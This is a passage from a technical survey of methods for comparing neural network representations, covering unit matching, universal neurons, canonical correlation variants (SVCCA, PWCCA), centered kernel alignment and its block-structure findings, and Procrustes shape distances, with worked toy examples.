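| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Each original unit has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each rotated unit, so the best one-to-one matching has an average correlation of 0.71. Yet the rotated layer contains all the original information. Adding its two units and multiplying by 0.71 recovers unit 1 exactly, and subtracting its first unit from its second and multiplying by 0.71 recovers unit 2. RSA with straight-line distances would give the two layers a perfect score.

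If a rotation mixes n uncorrelated units of equal variance in equal shares, every correlation between an original and a rotated unit has magnitude 1/√n. The correlations therefore weaken as the number of units grows, and for 64 units their magnitude is 0.125. Unit matching would find almost nothing, although a linear readout could still recover every original unit.

Two networks can carry the same information along different axes, so a poor match between individual units is weak evidence that they carry different information. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this problem by comparing subspaces regardless of their axes. Some later researchers instead used independent component analysis (ICA) to look for better axes before matching.

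### Universal neurons in language models

Researchers who study language models usually call hidden units neurons, and a universal neuron is one with close counterparts in separately trained models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for universal neurons in two sizes of GPT-2, with five models of each size trained from different random starts. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each unit in one model, they found the most correlated unit in each of the other four models of the same size.

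The best of tens of thousands of candidates can have a fairly high correlation by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them and replaces the layer's units with random mixtures of those units. A unit's excess correlation is its best correlation with real units minus its best correlation with the mixtures, averaged over the other models. Because the mixtures keep the layer's information but change its axes, the excess measures how much the individual units add to the match.

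In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 units, or about 1.3 per cent, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 4.16 per cent in the small model and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. These figures depend heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method on five small models. Late in training, 11.33 per cent of units passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71 per cent at 0.5 and 2.41 per cent at 0.6.

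Many of the universal units had recognisable roles, such as responding to one word, the previous token, the position in the text or a medical or other topic. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee and colleagues found units that responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. They nevertheless concluded that most of what a model does should not be studied at the level of single units.

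Universal units may have a disproportionate effect on a model's predictions. Nandan and colleagues set units' outputs to zero and measured the change in the model's predictions. Zeroing the universal units changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had little effect, which is surprising because the others made up about 95 per cent of the total. The result needs replication.

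Gurnee and colleagues suspected that larger models have a smaller share of universal units, but they had too few models to test this. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They counted two units as a match if each was the other's most highly correlated unit. The number of matches grew roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60 per cent. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

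Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by spreading features over combinations of units. In their mathematical model, the most useful features get units largely to themselves, and these units recur across separately trained networks. Less useful features share units in ways that differ from network to network. As the model predicts, the matched units became more selective in larger networks. One such unit almost perfectly picked out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. This account also explains why unit matching can miss much of what two networks have in common.

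### Layers of different widths

One-to-one assignment leaves some units unmatched when one layer is wider than the other. Greedy matching can still be used, but it favours wide layers. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two three-unit layers, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a six-unit layer, Z, that contains a match for every unit in both. Greedy matching from the smaller layer gives a perfect score to X and Z and to Y and Z, but a score of zero to X and Y.

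Their alternative, soft matching, lets units divide themselves among several partners. If the layers have Nₓ and N_y units, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i in one and unit j in the other, the score is

maximum over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ,

where no entry of P is negative, each row sums to 1/Nₓ and each column sums to 1/N_y. Every unit in a layer therefore has equal weight, and each layer has a total weight of 1. When the widths are equal, the best P is normally a one-to-one assignment. In the example, soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5, because half of Z has no counterpart in X.

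Soft matching is sensitive to duplicates because it gives the units in each layer equal weight. For example, we can split network A's first unit into two copies and compare the new layer with the original on the four inputs above. Each unit has a weight of 1/2 in the original layer and 1/3 in the wider one. The original second unit can therefore match only 1/3 of weight with its counterpart, and its remaining 1/6 has to go to a copy of the first unit, with which it has no correlation. The score is 5/6, or 0.83, although the networks compute the same function. Greedy matching would give 1 in both directions.

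*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching from units to layers. A layer can correspond partly to several layers of the other network, so the method can compare networks of different depths.

### Comparing the inputs that activate each unit

A ReLU unit is active on some inputs and outputs zero on the rest. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposes matching units by the overlap between the sets of inputs that activate them. The distance between two units is the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of inputs that activate only one of them, among those that activate at least one. On the original three probe inputs, network A's first unit is active on (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its second on (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two of the three inputs activate only one unit, so the distance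 is 2/3.

Rescaling a ReLU unit by a positive factor does not change which inputs activate it, so networks A and C match perfectly. But the method ignores how strongly each unit responds, so two units that are active on every probe input have a distance of zero, even if their activations are unrelated.

Kutomanov tested the method on two networks with 32 hidden units each, trained to tell whether points in a square lay inside an ellipse. Both were about 99 per cent accurate. When units were paired one-to-one across the two networks, the average distance between paired units was 0.156, with individual pairs ranging from about 0.005 to 0.82. A faster version, which estimates the overlaps from short random summaries, gave an average of 0.170.

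Kutomanov takes the average as a sign of fairly high similarity, but the experiment had no null baseline. With two-dimensional inputs, each unit is active on one side of a straight line. Two units whose lines cross at the centre of the square at an angle of 15 degrees are only about 0.15 apart, so 32 unrelated units might have matches nearly as close. The method also leaves out unmatched units when the layers have different widths.

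### Whether individual axes matter

Researchers call a layer's axes privileged if something about the network makes the directions of its individual units special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes this as an incentive for features to line up with units, but notes that features often do not. Whether a network would work as well with other axes is a different question from whether separately trained networks arrive at the same ones.

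Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that trained networks depend on their particular axes, but that separately trained networks do not converge on the same ones. They randomly rotated a layer's values before the activation function, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest, but retraining could not restore the lost accuracy. When they did this to successive layers, the networks lost about as much accuracy as if those layers had never been trained. To compare separately trained networks, they matched units using the best one-to-one assignment. Making the networks up to 32 times as wide did not improve the match, and at most of the widths tested, untrained networks matched better than trained ones.

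This result also bears on merging networks, a practical use of unit matching. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how reordering one network's units to match another's can let engineers average the two sets of weights into a single working network. Merging usually works better in wide networks. Brown and colleagues found that averaging improved with width even without reordering, and attributed much of the improvement to wide networks' greater tolerance of noise, so better merging may not mean that the units of wide networks correspond more closely.

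Khosla and Williams found more agreement between axes, using a different baseline. They took pairs of trained image classifiers and gradually rotated the activations of one. The soft-matching score fell as the rotation increased, even when the networks had different designs or training sets. Trained units therefore match better than random mixtures of the same units, which is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that training need not make units match better than they did before training.

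If the axes of activation space matter, a similarity measure that ignores rotations can give a perfect score to two layers that are not interchangeable as inputs to a ReLU. Such a measure can still show that a linear readout can get the same information from both layers, but showing that their units play the same roles requires comparing the units.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that the two kinds of comparison agree under certain conditions. A ReLU unit's response bends where its weighted input crosses zero, and an invertible linear map cannot remove that bend. If linear maps exactly relate two networks' values just before one layer of ReLUs and again just before the next, the bends must fall in the same places, so the units must match up to scale. A linear match at one layer alone is not enough. The theorem covers only units that the task uses, which are those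 whose weighted inputs fall on both sides of the bend and whose outputs affect the next layer. An approximate version covers networks that nearly meet these conditions.

A perfect match between axes does not guarantee a high score on every measure that ignores rotations. Yamins and Nayebi point out that two layers can have the same axes but different numbers of copies of each, which changes the distances that RSA compares, as splitting network A's first unit did.

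## Comparing subspaces with canonical correlation, 2017 and 2018

The result of unit matching can change when an invertible linear map mixes a layer's units, even though the next layer can undo any such map. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) therefore wanted a measure that these maps would not affect.

Raghu and colleagues treated a layer as a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of the columns of its activation matrix. Invertible mixing changes the columns but not the subspace. To compare subspaces, they used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method that Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936.

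### How canonical correlation works

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe set. With centred activation matrices X and Y and lists of weights w and v, the first canonical correlation is

ρ₁ = maximum over w and v of (Xw)·(Yv) / (‖Xw‖ ‖Yv‖).

The second canonical correlation is the highest correlation between a new pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own layer. The process repeats until the smaller layer has no directions left. Every canonical correlation lies between 0 and 1. The usual similarity score is their mean, though some researchers average the squares instead.

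Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show how to find all the pairs at once. The derivation has three steps:

1. Whiten each matrix, so that its columns have length 1 and are uncorrelated. The whitened form of X is Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and Q_Y is defined in the same way.
2. Rewrite the weighted sums as Xw = Q_X a and Yv = Q_Y b. Because Q_XᵀQ_X = I, the length of Xw is simply the length of a, and the correlation becomes aᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).
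3. Compute the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, which are the factors by which this matrix stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is ρ₁, and the others, in descending order, are the remaining canonical correlations.

For the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), network A's centred columns are (−½, ½, −½, ½) and (−½, −½, ½, ½). These already have length 1 and are uncorrelated, so whitening does not change them. Whitening network C divides its first column by ten, which produces the same matrix. The product Q_XᵀQ_Y is therefore the identity, and both canonical correlations are 1, a perfect match between A and C.

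Rotating A's activations by 45 degrees also gives a score of 1, although the best one-to-one matching of units had an average correlation of only 0.71. Splitting A's first unit into two copies adds no new direction, so the score is again 1 once the redundant dimension is removed.

Another layer, P, partially matches A. Its first unit has the same activations as A's first unit, and its second unit gives 1 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 for the other two inputs. This second unit is uncorrelated with both of A's units, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5.

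### Discounting faint directions

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so CCA counts a direction along which the activations barely vary as much as one along which they vary widely. Suppose two layers of 200 units share 50 strong directions, and the other 150 directions in each contain faint, unrelated noise. Even with a very large probe set, the mean canonical correlation is only about 0.25.

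Raghu and colleagues found evidence that networks don't need most of the directions in a layer. They compared a fully connected layer of 512 units in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, then restricted the layer's output to the directions their method ranked highest. With 25 directions and no retraining, accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512. Matching that accuracy with random units, or with the most active ones, required far more than 25. Each useful direction was also spread over several units. In one layer, keeping 100 well-chosen units gave lower accuracy than keeping 20 directions.

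Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) therefore removes low-variance directions before the comparison. In each layer, it finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and keeps the fewest that together explain 99 per cent of the variance. It then applies CCA to the directions it kept. In the example with 200 units, the score rises from 0.25 to 1 if the noise is faint enough to be removed.

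Because of its threshold, SVCCA can give a low score to two networks that compute the same function. Let network D be network A with its second unit, instead of its first, multiplied by ten and that unit's outgoing weight divided by ten. C and D compute the same function, and CCA gives them a score of 1. On the four inputs, C's first unit has just over 99 per cent of C's variance, and D's second unit has the same share of D's. SVCCA therefore keeps only those two units, which are uncorrelated, and gives a score of 0. (The appendix to *SVCCA* applies the threshold to the singular values, not to their squares, so the factor would have to be at least 99 instead of ten.) As Kornblith and colleagues point out, SVCCA is invariant to invertible linear maps only when they leave the retained subspace unchanged.

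Morcos and colleagues replaced the threshold with weights, in a method called projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical sum in the first layer, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the column for unit j. The weight and the score are

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ| and PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ.

A direction that accounts for more of the layer's activations therefore gets more weight. Comparing A with P gives two equal weights and a score of 0.5. Comparing C with P gives weights of 10 and 1 and a score of 0.91, because the unit they share dominates C. If the weights come from P instead, the score for the same pair is 0.5, so PWCCA is asymmetric. Klabunde and colleagues list it as sensitive even to rotations and reorderings of the units.

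Morcos and colleagues based their case for weighting on how networks change during training. They compared a layer at successive points with its final state and found many canonical correlations still changing after the network's performance had levelled off. They also selected the 100 directions that agreed best between an early point and the middle of training, and the 100 that agreed worst. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second soon lost its correlation with the layer. They interpreted the stable directions as signal and the others as noise that the task did not need.

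A synthetic test used 200 units and 2,000 inputs, with the number of shared directions varied from 20 to 199 and the rest filled with weaker noise. The plain mean fell sharply as noise took up more directions, SVCCA did better, and PWCCA changed least. The test assumes that signal is stronger than noise, as PWCCA's weights do, so it gives little evidence about layers in which a faint direction affects the output.

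A tutorial for the researchers' code, reproduced in notebook.community's *Introduction*, shows how much the choice matters. It compares the 500-unit second hidden layers of two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It uses 10,000 images as the probe set and random numbers as a null baseline.

| Score | Trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all canonical correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
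| Mean of the 20 highest | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The same two layers could appear rather different or almost identical. Picking the 20 highest correlations after computing them also raises the baseline to 0.41, whereas SVCCA picks its 20 directions without using the other network.

### The order in which layers settle

In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, Raghu and colleagues (2017) used SVCCA to follow a convolutional network and a residual network as they trained on CIFAR-10. (A residual network has connections that carry activations past some of its layers.) They compared every layer at several points in training with every layer of the finished network, and show results at 0, 35, 75 and 100 per cent of training. Layers near the input reached their final representations before higher layers did, except for the very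 top layers.

A high score here means that a layer matches its final state up to a linear map, so its weights could still be changing. The researchers tested whether layers could be fixed early with Freeze Training, which stops updating them one after another, starting from the input. In the convolutional network, they froze each layer after a share of training equal to its relative position, so the fifth of ten layers would stop halfway. Over ten runs, both kinds of network generalised better than with ordinary training and needed less computation. Freezing the lower layers should have done harm if they still needed important changes. Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the code repository, nevertheless calls these experiments preliminary and lists other designs and learning rates as open questions.

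On two language datasets, Morcos and colleagues found the same order in recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. The order also appeared with straight-line and cosine distances, but with more noise. In a deeper recurrent network, the pattern depended noticeably on the weighting and was different with the unweighted mean.

### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

A large enough network can learn an image set whose labels have been shuffled at random, but only by memorising the images, since the labels follow no rule that applies to new ones. Morcos and colleagues asked whether the hidden-unit activations of such networks are as similar to one another as those of networks that learn the real task.

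The researchers trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five more of the same design with one shared set of shuffled labels. Every network reached almost zero error on its training data. They then averaged each convolutional channel over the image and computed the PWCCA distance (1 minus the PWCCA score) between every pair of networks on the training images.

In the early layers, all pairs of networks were about equally similar, whichever labels they had learned. In later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were, though still well short of a perfect match. Two memorising networks, though trained on identical labels, were as dissimilar as a memorising network and a generalising one.

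The memorising networks gave nearly identical outputs on the training images, even though their hidden layers differed. On test images their outputs diverged, while those of the generalising networks stayed similar. Comparing the memorising networks' hidden layers therefore revealed a difference that comparing their outputs on the probe set did not. Euclidean and cosine distances missed the contrast between the two groups. Unweighted CCA captured most of it, but not the renewed similarity of the generalising networks in the last two layers.

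Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks at widths from a quarter to seven times the standard design. The average distance within a group fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 as width increased. In untrained networks it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect came from training. Distance correlated with test accuracy at −0.96, and the researchers suggested that distance on the training data might predict accuracy without a separate validation set. But wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so width alone could explain the correlation.

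Another experiment varied the learning rate across 200 networks of the same design. The networks formed five clusters based on their CCA distances at the eighth layer, and these clusters corresponded to the learning rates. Earlier work had grouped the same networks by how well they kept their accuracy when filters were deleted, and the two groupings agreed almost perfectly. This is better evidence of a link with function, because the deletion test does not use CCA.

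### Too few probe inputs

With a small probe set, CCA can find a perfect match between unrelated layers. With three inputs, for example, each centred column has three entries that sum to zero, so every column lies in the same plane. Two units span that plane unless one's centred column is a multiple of the other's, so any two layers that each contain such a pair have the same subspace. A and C score 1 on the original three inputs, but so do A and a copy of A with its rows shuffled.

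Adding the input (0, 0) helps only a little. The centred columns now lie in a three-dimensional space, where any two planes through the origin share a line, so the first canonical correlation is always 1. The score between A and its shuffled copy, averaged over all 24 orders of the rows, is 0.67.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that, like CCA, is invariant to invertible linear maps can fail to distinguish representations when there are at least as many units as inputs. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n inputs as rows and p units as columns, where p is at least n, and suppose that each matrix has linearly independent rows. Extra rows, perpendicular to the existing ones, can extend both to square invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix M = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XM = Y. The measure must therefore treat X and Y as identical, whatever the networks have learned.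 Centring removes one dimension, so for CCA the problem begins at n − 1 units.

The problem shrinks slowly as the probe set grows. For two layers of random activations, the expected mean of the squared canonical correlations is p/(n − 1), where p is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of inputs. With 500 units and 10,000 inputs this is 0.05, or correlations of about 0.2, as in the MNIST baseline. The notebook.community tutorial recommends five to ten times as many inputs as units. Even with ten times as many, the formula gives 0.1, or typical correlations of about 0.3. The tutorial's other recommendation, to compute a baseline for the same widths and number of inputs, is therefore just as important. Later researchers built such baselines by shuffling the inputs.

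When every canonical correlation is one, PWCCA also equals one, because it is a weighted average of those correlations. SVCCA can help by reducing the number of directions, but only if a few directions hold most of the variance.

Convolutional layers are especially likely to have more units than there are inputs. A layer with 64 channels on images of 32 by 32 pixels has 65,536 units when flattened, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. To compare a layer with the same layer in another network, Raghu and colleagues could instead treat each image position as a separate input, which leaves 64 units and multiplies the number of inputs by 1,024. This does not work for layers at different depths, because their positions correspond to different patches of the image.

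Kornblith and colleagues tested whether the measures could be used to identify corresponding layers. They trained ten convolutional networks of one design from different starting weights and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in each of the other networks. With nine candidate layers, guessing would give an accuracy of about 11 per cent. Mean CCA achieved 1.4 per cent, PWCCA 11.1 per cent, and the two versions of SVCCA 9.9 and 15.1 per cent. Unequal baselines may partly explain the low accuracy. The first layer of these networks has 16,384 units when flattened, so on 50,000 images even a random layer of that width would have a mean squared correlation of about a third with any narrower layer.

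CCA and its variants did poorly on convolutional networks but well on transformers trained to translate English into German, where all layers had the same width and the probe set contained 75,804 tokens. They identified the right layer in the transformers in about 76 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the variant and on where in the layer the activations were recorded.

Recording too few units causes the opposite error, which matters in neuroscience because an experiment records only a small sample of a brain region's neurons. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that this makes CCA underestimate the similarity of the full populations, and they propose a correction. Using more probe inputs would not make up for the missing neurons. For artificial networks, where every unit is available, Kornblith and colleagues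 proposed a measure that is less invariant than CCA. It ignores rotations but not unequal stretching.

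## Kernel alignment and shape distances, 2019 to 2021

CCA gives networks A and C a perfect score, although C's first unit is ten times as active as A's. Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should reflect this difference, because the scale of each direction in activation space affects how a network learns.

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. In a linear model, the error falls fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Suppose we train a linear readout this way on network C's activations for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). After centring, C's two columns have squared lengths of 100 and 1. Each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the squared length and η is the step size. With η = 0.01, training removes the error along C's first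 direction in one step but takes 69 steps to halve it along the second. Both of network A's columns have a squared length of 1, so a readout trained on A learns both directions at the same rate. Rotating the activations would not change these rates.

Kornblith and colleagues also pointed to the common use of batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, and of style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. Style transfer relies on distances between activations, and those distances come mostly from the directions with the largest variance.

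This argument is about how networks learn, not what they compute once trained. A and C are still functionally equivalent, so a measure that is sensitive to scale will give some pairs of equivalent networks a score below 1.

### Centered kernel alignment

The measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, centered kernel alignment (CKA), resembles RSA. It builds a table for each network with one row and one column per input, but the entries are similarities instead of distances. The function that computes them is called a kernel, and the linear kernel is simply the inner product of two activation patterns. Linear CKA has four steps:

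1. Centre the activation matrices X and Y.
2. Compute the tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. An entry is large and positive when two inputs move the activations away from their mean in the same direction, and negative when they move them in opposite directions.
3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up the products. Dividing the total by (n − 1)², where n is the number of inputs, gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and other researchers introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent.
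4. Divide HSIC(K, L) by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L). The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not change if all of a network's activations grow by the same factor.

For networks A and C and the three original probe inputs, the tables contain these entries, multiplied by nine to clear the fractions:

| Pair of inputs | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) with itself | 5 | 104 |
| (0, 1) with itself | 5 | 401 |
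| (1, 1) with itself | 2 | 101 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −4 | −202 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | −1 | 98 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | −1 | −199 |

The full tables contain each of the last three entries twice, so the products add up to 4,545. The square roots of the summed squares are 9.49 for A and 601.5 for C, so A and C score 4,545 / (9.49 × 601.5), or about 0.80. Networks A and B score 1, because reordering the units leaves every inner product unchanged. Splitting A's first unit into two copies gives a network that still scores 0.97 with the original.

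The same score can be computed from the units instead of the inputs:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator takes the inner product of every unit in one layer with every unit in the other, squares it and adds up the results. Statisticians had used this quantity long before, as Tucker's congruence coefficient in 1951 and as the RV coefficient in 1976.

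Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with another similarity function and centres the resulting tables. Kornblith and colleagues tried the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the straight-line distance between two activation patterns. The kernel equals 1 when the patterns are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A small bandwidth σ makes the score depend mainly on which inputs are close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between activation patterns, and in most experiments they got results similar to those of linear CKA.

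Unlike CCA, CKA can still distinguish layers that have more units than there are probe inputs. But three inputs are too few for the score between A and C to be evidence of similarity. When A is compared with itself after its rows are shuffled, linear CKA is 0.7 for four of the six orders of the inputs, and the average over all six is 0.80, which is no lower than the score for A and C. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes an unbiased version of CKA that removes the inflation caused by small samples.

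### Finding the same layer in another network

The layer-matching test, in which CCA did poorly on convolutional networks, gave the main evidence for CKA. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each measure that Kornblith and colleagues tested picked the right layer. The ranges for transformers cover four places within each layer where the researchers recorded activations.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
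|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
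| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

Linear HSIC is linear CKA without the normalization, so most of CKA's success on the convolutional networks depended on correcting for the overall size of the activations. On the transformers, CKA was not consistently better than CCA.

The transformer results give direct evidence that the scale of each unit's activations carries information. Each transformer layer includes a step that multiplies every unit by its own learned factor. Mean canonical correlation ignores such rescaling, so it identified 85.3 per cent of layers both before and after this step. The accuracy of linear CKA rose from 78.6 per cent before the step to 95.6 per cent after it. The learned factors therefore differed between layers in a way that recurred across separately trained networks.

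The test assumes that layers in the same position perform the same function, which is reasonable for networks with the same architecture. But it checks only which layer scores highest, so a measure could pass even if all its scores lay between 0.90 and 0.91. Passing therefore does not establish how much functional similarity a CKA of 0.8 represents.

### Effects of depth, width and training data

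CKA can also compare layers within a single network. Kornblith and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks of 10, 18, 34 and 66 layers on CIFAR-10. Mean accuracy rose from 93.9 per cent at 10 layers to 94.8 per cent at 18, then fell to 93.7 per cent at 34 and 91.3 per cent at 66. In the deepest network, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations and found that its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This check doesn't use CKA, so it is independent evidence that the later layers contributed little.

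Wider networks trained from different starting weights were more similar to each other, and CKA approached 1 at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones. Morcos and colleagues had found the same trend with PWCCA, though greater width can raise CKA even between unrelated layers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, had similar early layers but different later ones. Trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones, so their shared architecture did not explain the similarity.

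Kornblith and colleagues also computed CKA separately for the images in each CIFAR-10 category and averaged the results, a within-category check that was missing from the colour-naming experiments. The averages were close to the scores for all the images together, so the networks also represented the relationships between images within a category similarly.

### Blocks of similar layers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used linear CKA to compare every pair of layers in residual networks of various sizes. To save memory, they averaged unbiased HSIC estimates over batches of 256 images. They plotted the scores as a heatmap with the layers in order along both axes. In very wide or very deep networks, a large bright square appeared, mostly in the later layers, showing that a long run of layers were all highly similar to one another. They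 called this pattern the block structure.

Whether blocks appeared depended on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on fewer images, blocks also appeared in narrower networks. Classifiers trained on successive layers within a block improved little from one layer to the next, and the researchers could delete some of the block's layers with little loss of accuracy.

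The formula for CKA helps explain the blocks. A layer's principal components are the directions that SVCCA ranks by variance. Let uᵢ be the unit-length pattern of values that component i produces over the probe inputs in one layer, and λᵢ its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for the other layer. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

CCA's mean squared correlation weights the same squared inner products equally, whereas CKA multiplies each by the variances of both components. A dominant component can therefore determine almost the whole CKA score. For example, if two identical layers each have one component with 90 per cent of the variance and ten others that share the rest equally, the largest component has more than 99 per cent of the total weight.

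Inside a block, the first principal component of the activations explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it, the blocks almost disappeared. The layers in a block still computed nonlinear functions, so a high similarity score between them did not mean that each layer copied the one before.

Layers outside the blocks were fairly similar across networks, but those inside were highly dissimilar, even when the networks differed only in their starting weights. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced both findings to a small group of test images whose values on the largest component were orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another of the same design.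 Plain blue images strongly activated the first network but not the second, and plain white images did the reverse.

Removing the most dominant 10 per cent of images eliminated the block in all three trained networks the researchers examined, and removing 1 per cent was enough in one of them. The networks' weights were unchanged, so the large differences in score came from the choice of probe inputs. A low CKA between two large networks may therefore reflect which background colour strongly activates each one, and is weak evidence of how they handle most images. Other kernels are also sensitive to the choice of inputs, although the linear kernel produced the clearest blocks. Later researchers found that they could deliberately change CKA while hardly altering a network's behaviour.

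The blocks were not necessary for good performance. Randomly changing the colours of training images reduced the blocks, and penalising the largest component removed them without harming accuracy on new images.

Wide and deep networks without blocks had similar layers at the same relative depth. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared 100 wide and 100 deep networks with almost the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10, the two groups tended to get different images wrong, and the difference was much larger than between two groups of the same design. On ImageNet, wide networks were about 0.3 percentage points more accurate on buildings and landscapes, and deep ones were about 0.3 points more accurate on consumer goods.

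### Procrustes distance

CKA compares tables and never matches up the two sets of activations. The Procrustes distance starts by rotating one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, with reflections allowed, and then measures the remaining mismatch. For centred matrices X and Y of equal width,

d(X, Y) = minimum over Q of ‖X − YQ‖, where QᵀQ = I.

Peter Schönemann solved this problem in 1966. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of XᵀY, then

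d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σσᵢ.

The sum of the singular values measures how well the layers overlap after the best rotation. Because d also depends on the overall size of the activations, researchers often divide the overlap by the sizes of the two matrices, which gives the normalised Procrustes similarity

s = Σσᵢ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖).

For A and C on the three inputs, the singular values are about 7.48 and 0.45, and the two matrices have sizes of 1.15 and 8.21. The similarity is therefore (7.48 + 0.45) / (1.15 × 8.21), or about 0.84. This is the cosine of an angle of about 0.58 radians (33 degrees), and the angle can also serve as a distance.

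The method comes from the statistical study of shape. In 1977 David Kendall defined the shape of a set of landmark points as what remains after ignoring their position, size and rotation. Researchers comparing networks use the probe inputs as the landmarks.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, by the neuroscientist Alex Williams with Kornblith and others, turned this idea into a family of distances. The user chooses how to preprocess the activations and which group of distance-preserving alignments to allow. Allowing only permutations gives a distance based on one-to-one unit matching, and allowing all orthogonal transformations gives the Procrustes distance. Whitening the activations first gives a distance based on CCA, and partial whitening gives intermediate measures.

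The same framework can account for the spatial layout of an image. If a convolutional layer is flattened into a single row per input, a rotation can mix channels from different positions, so the distance does not distinguish a coherent image from one with its pixels rearranged. Williams and colleagues therefore proposed a distance that rotates only the channels and applies the same rotation at every position. On CIFAR-10, this distance came close to its final value with far fewer images than the flattened distance, which was still rising at 10,000 images.

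### What the triangle inequality adds

A metric is a distance that is zero only for equivalent representations, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The inequality, d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y), means that the distance between two representations is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The Procrustes distance and the corresponding angle are both metrics.

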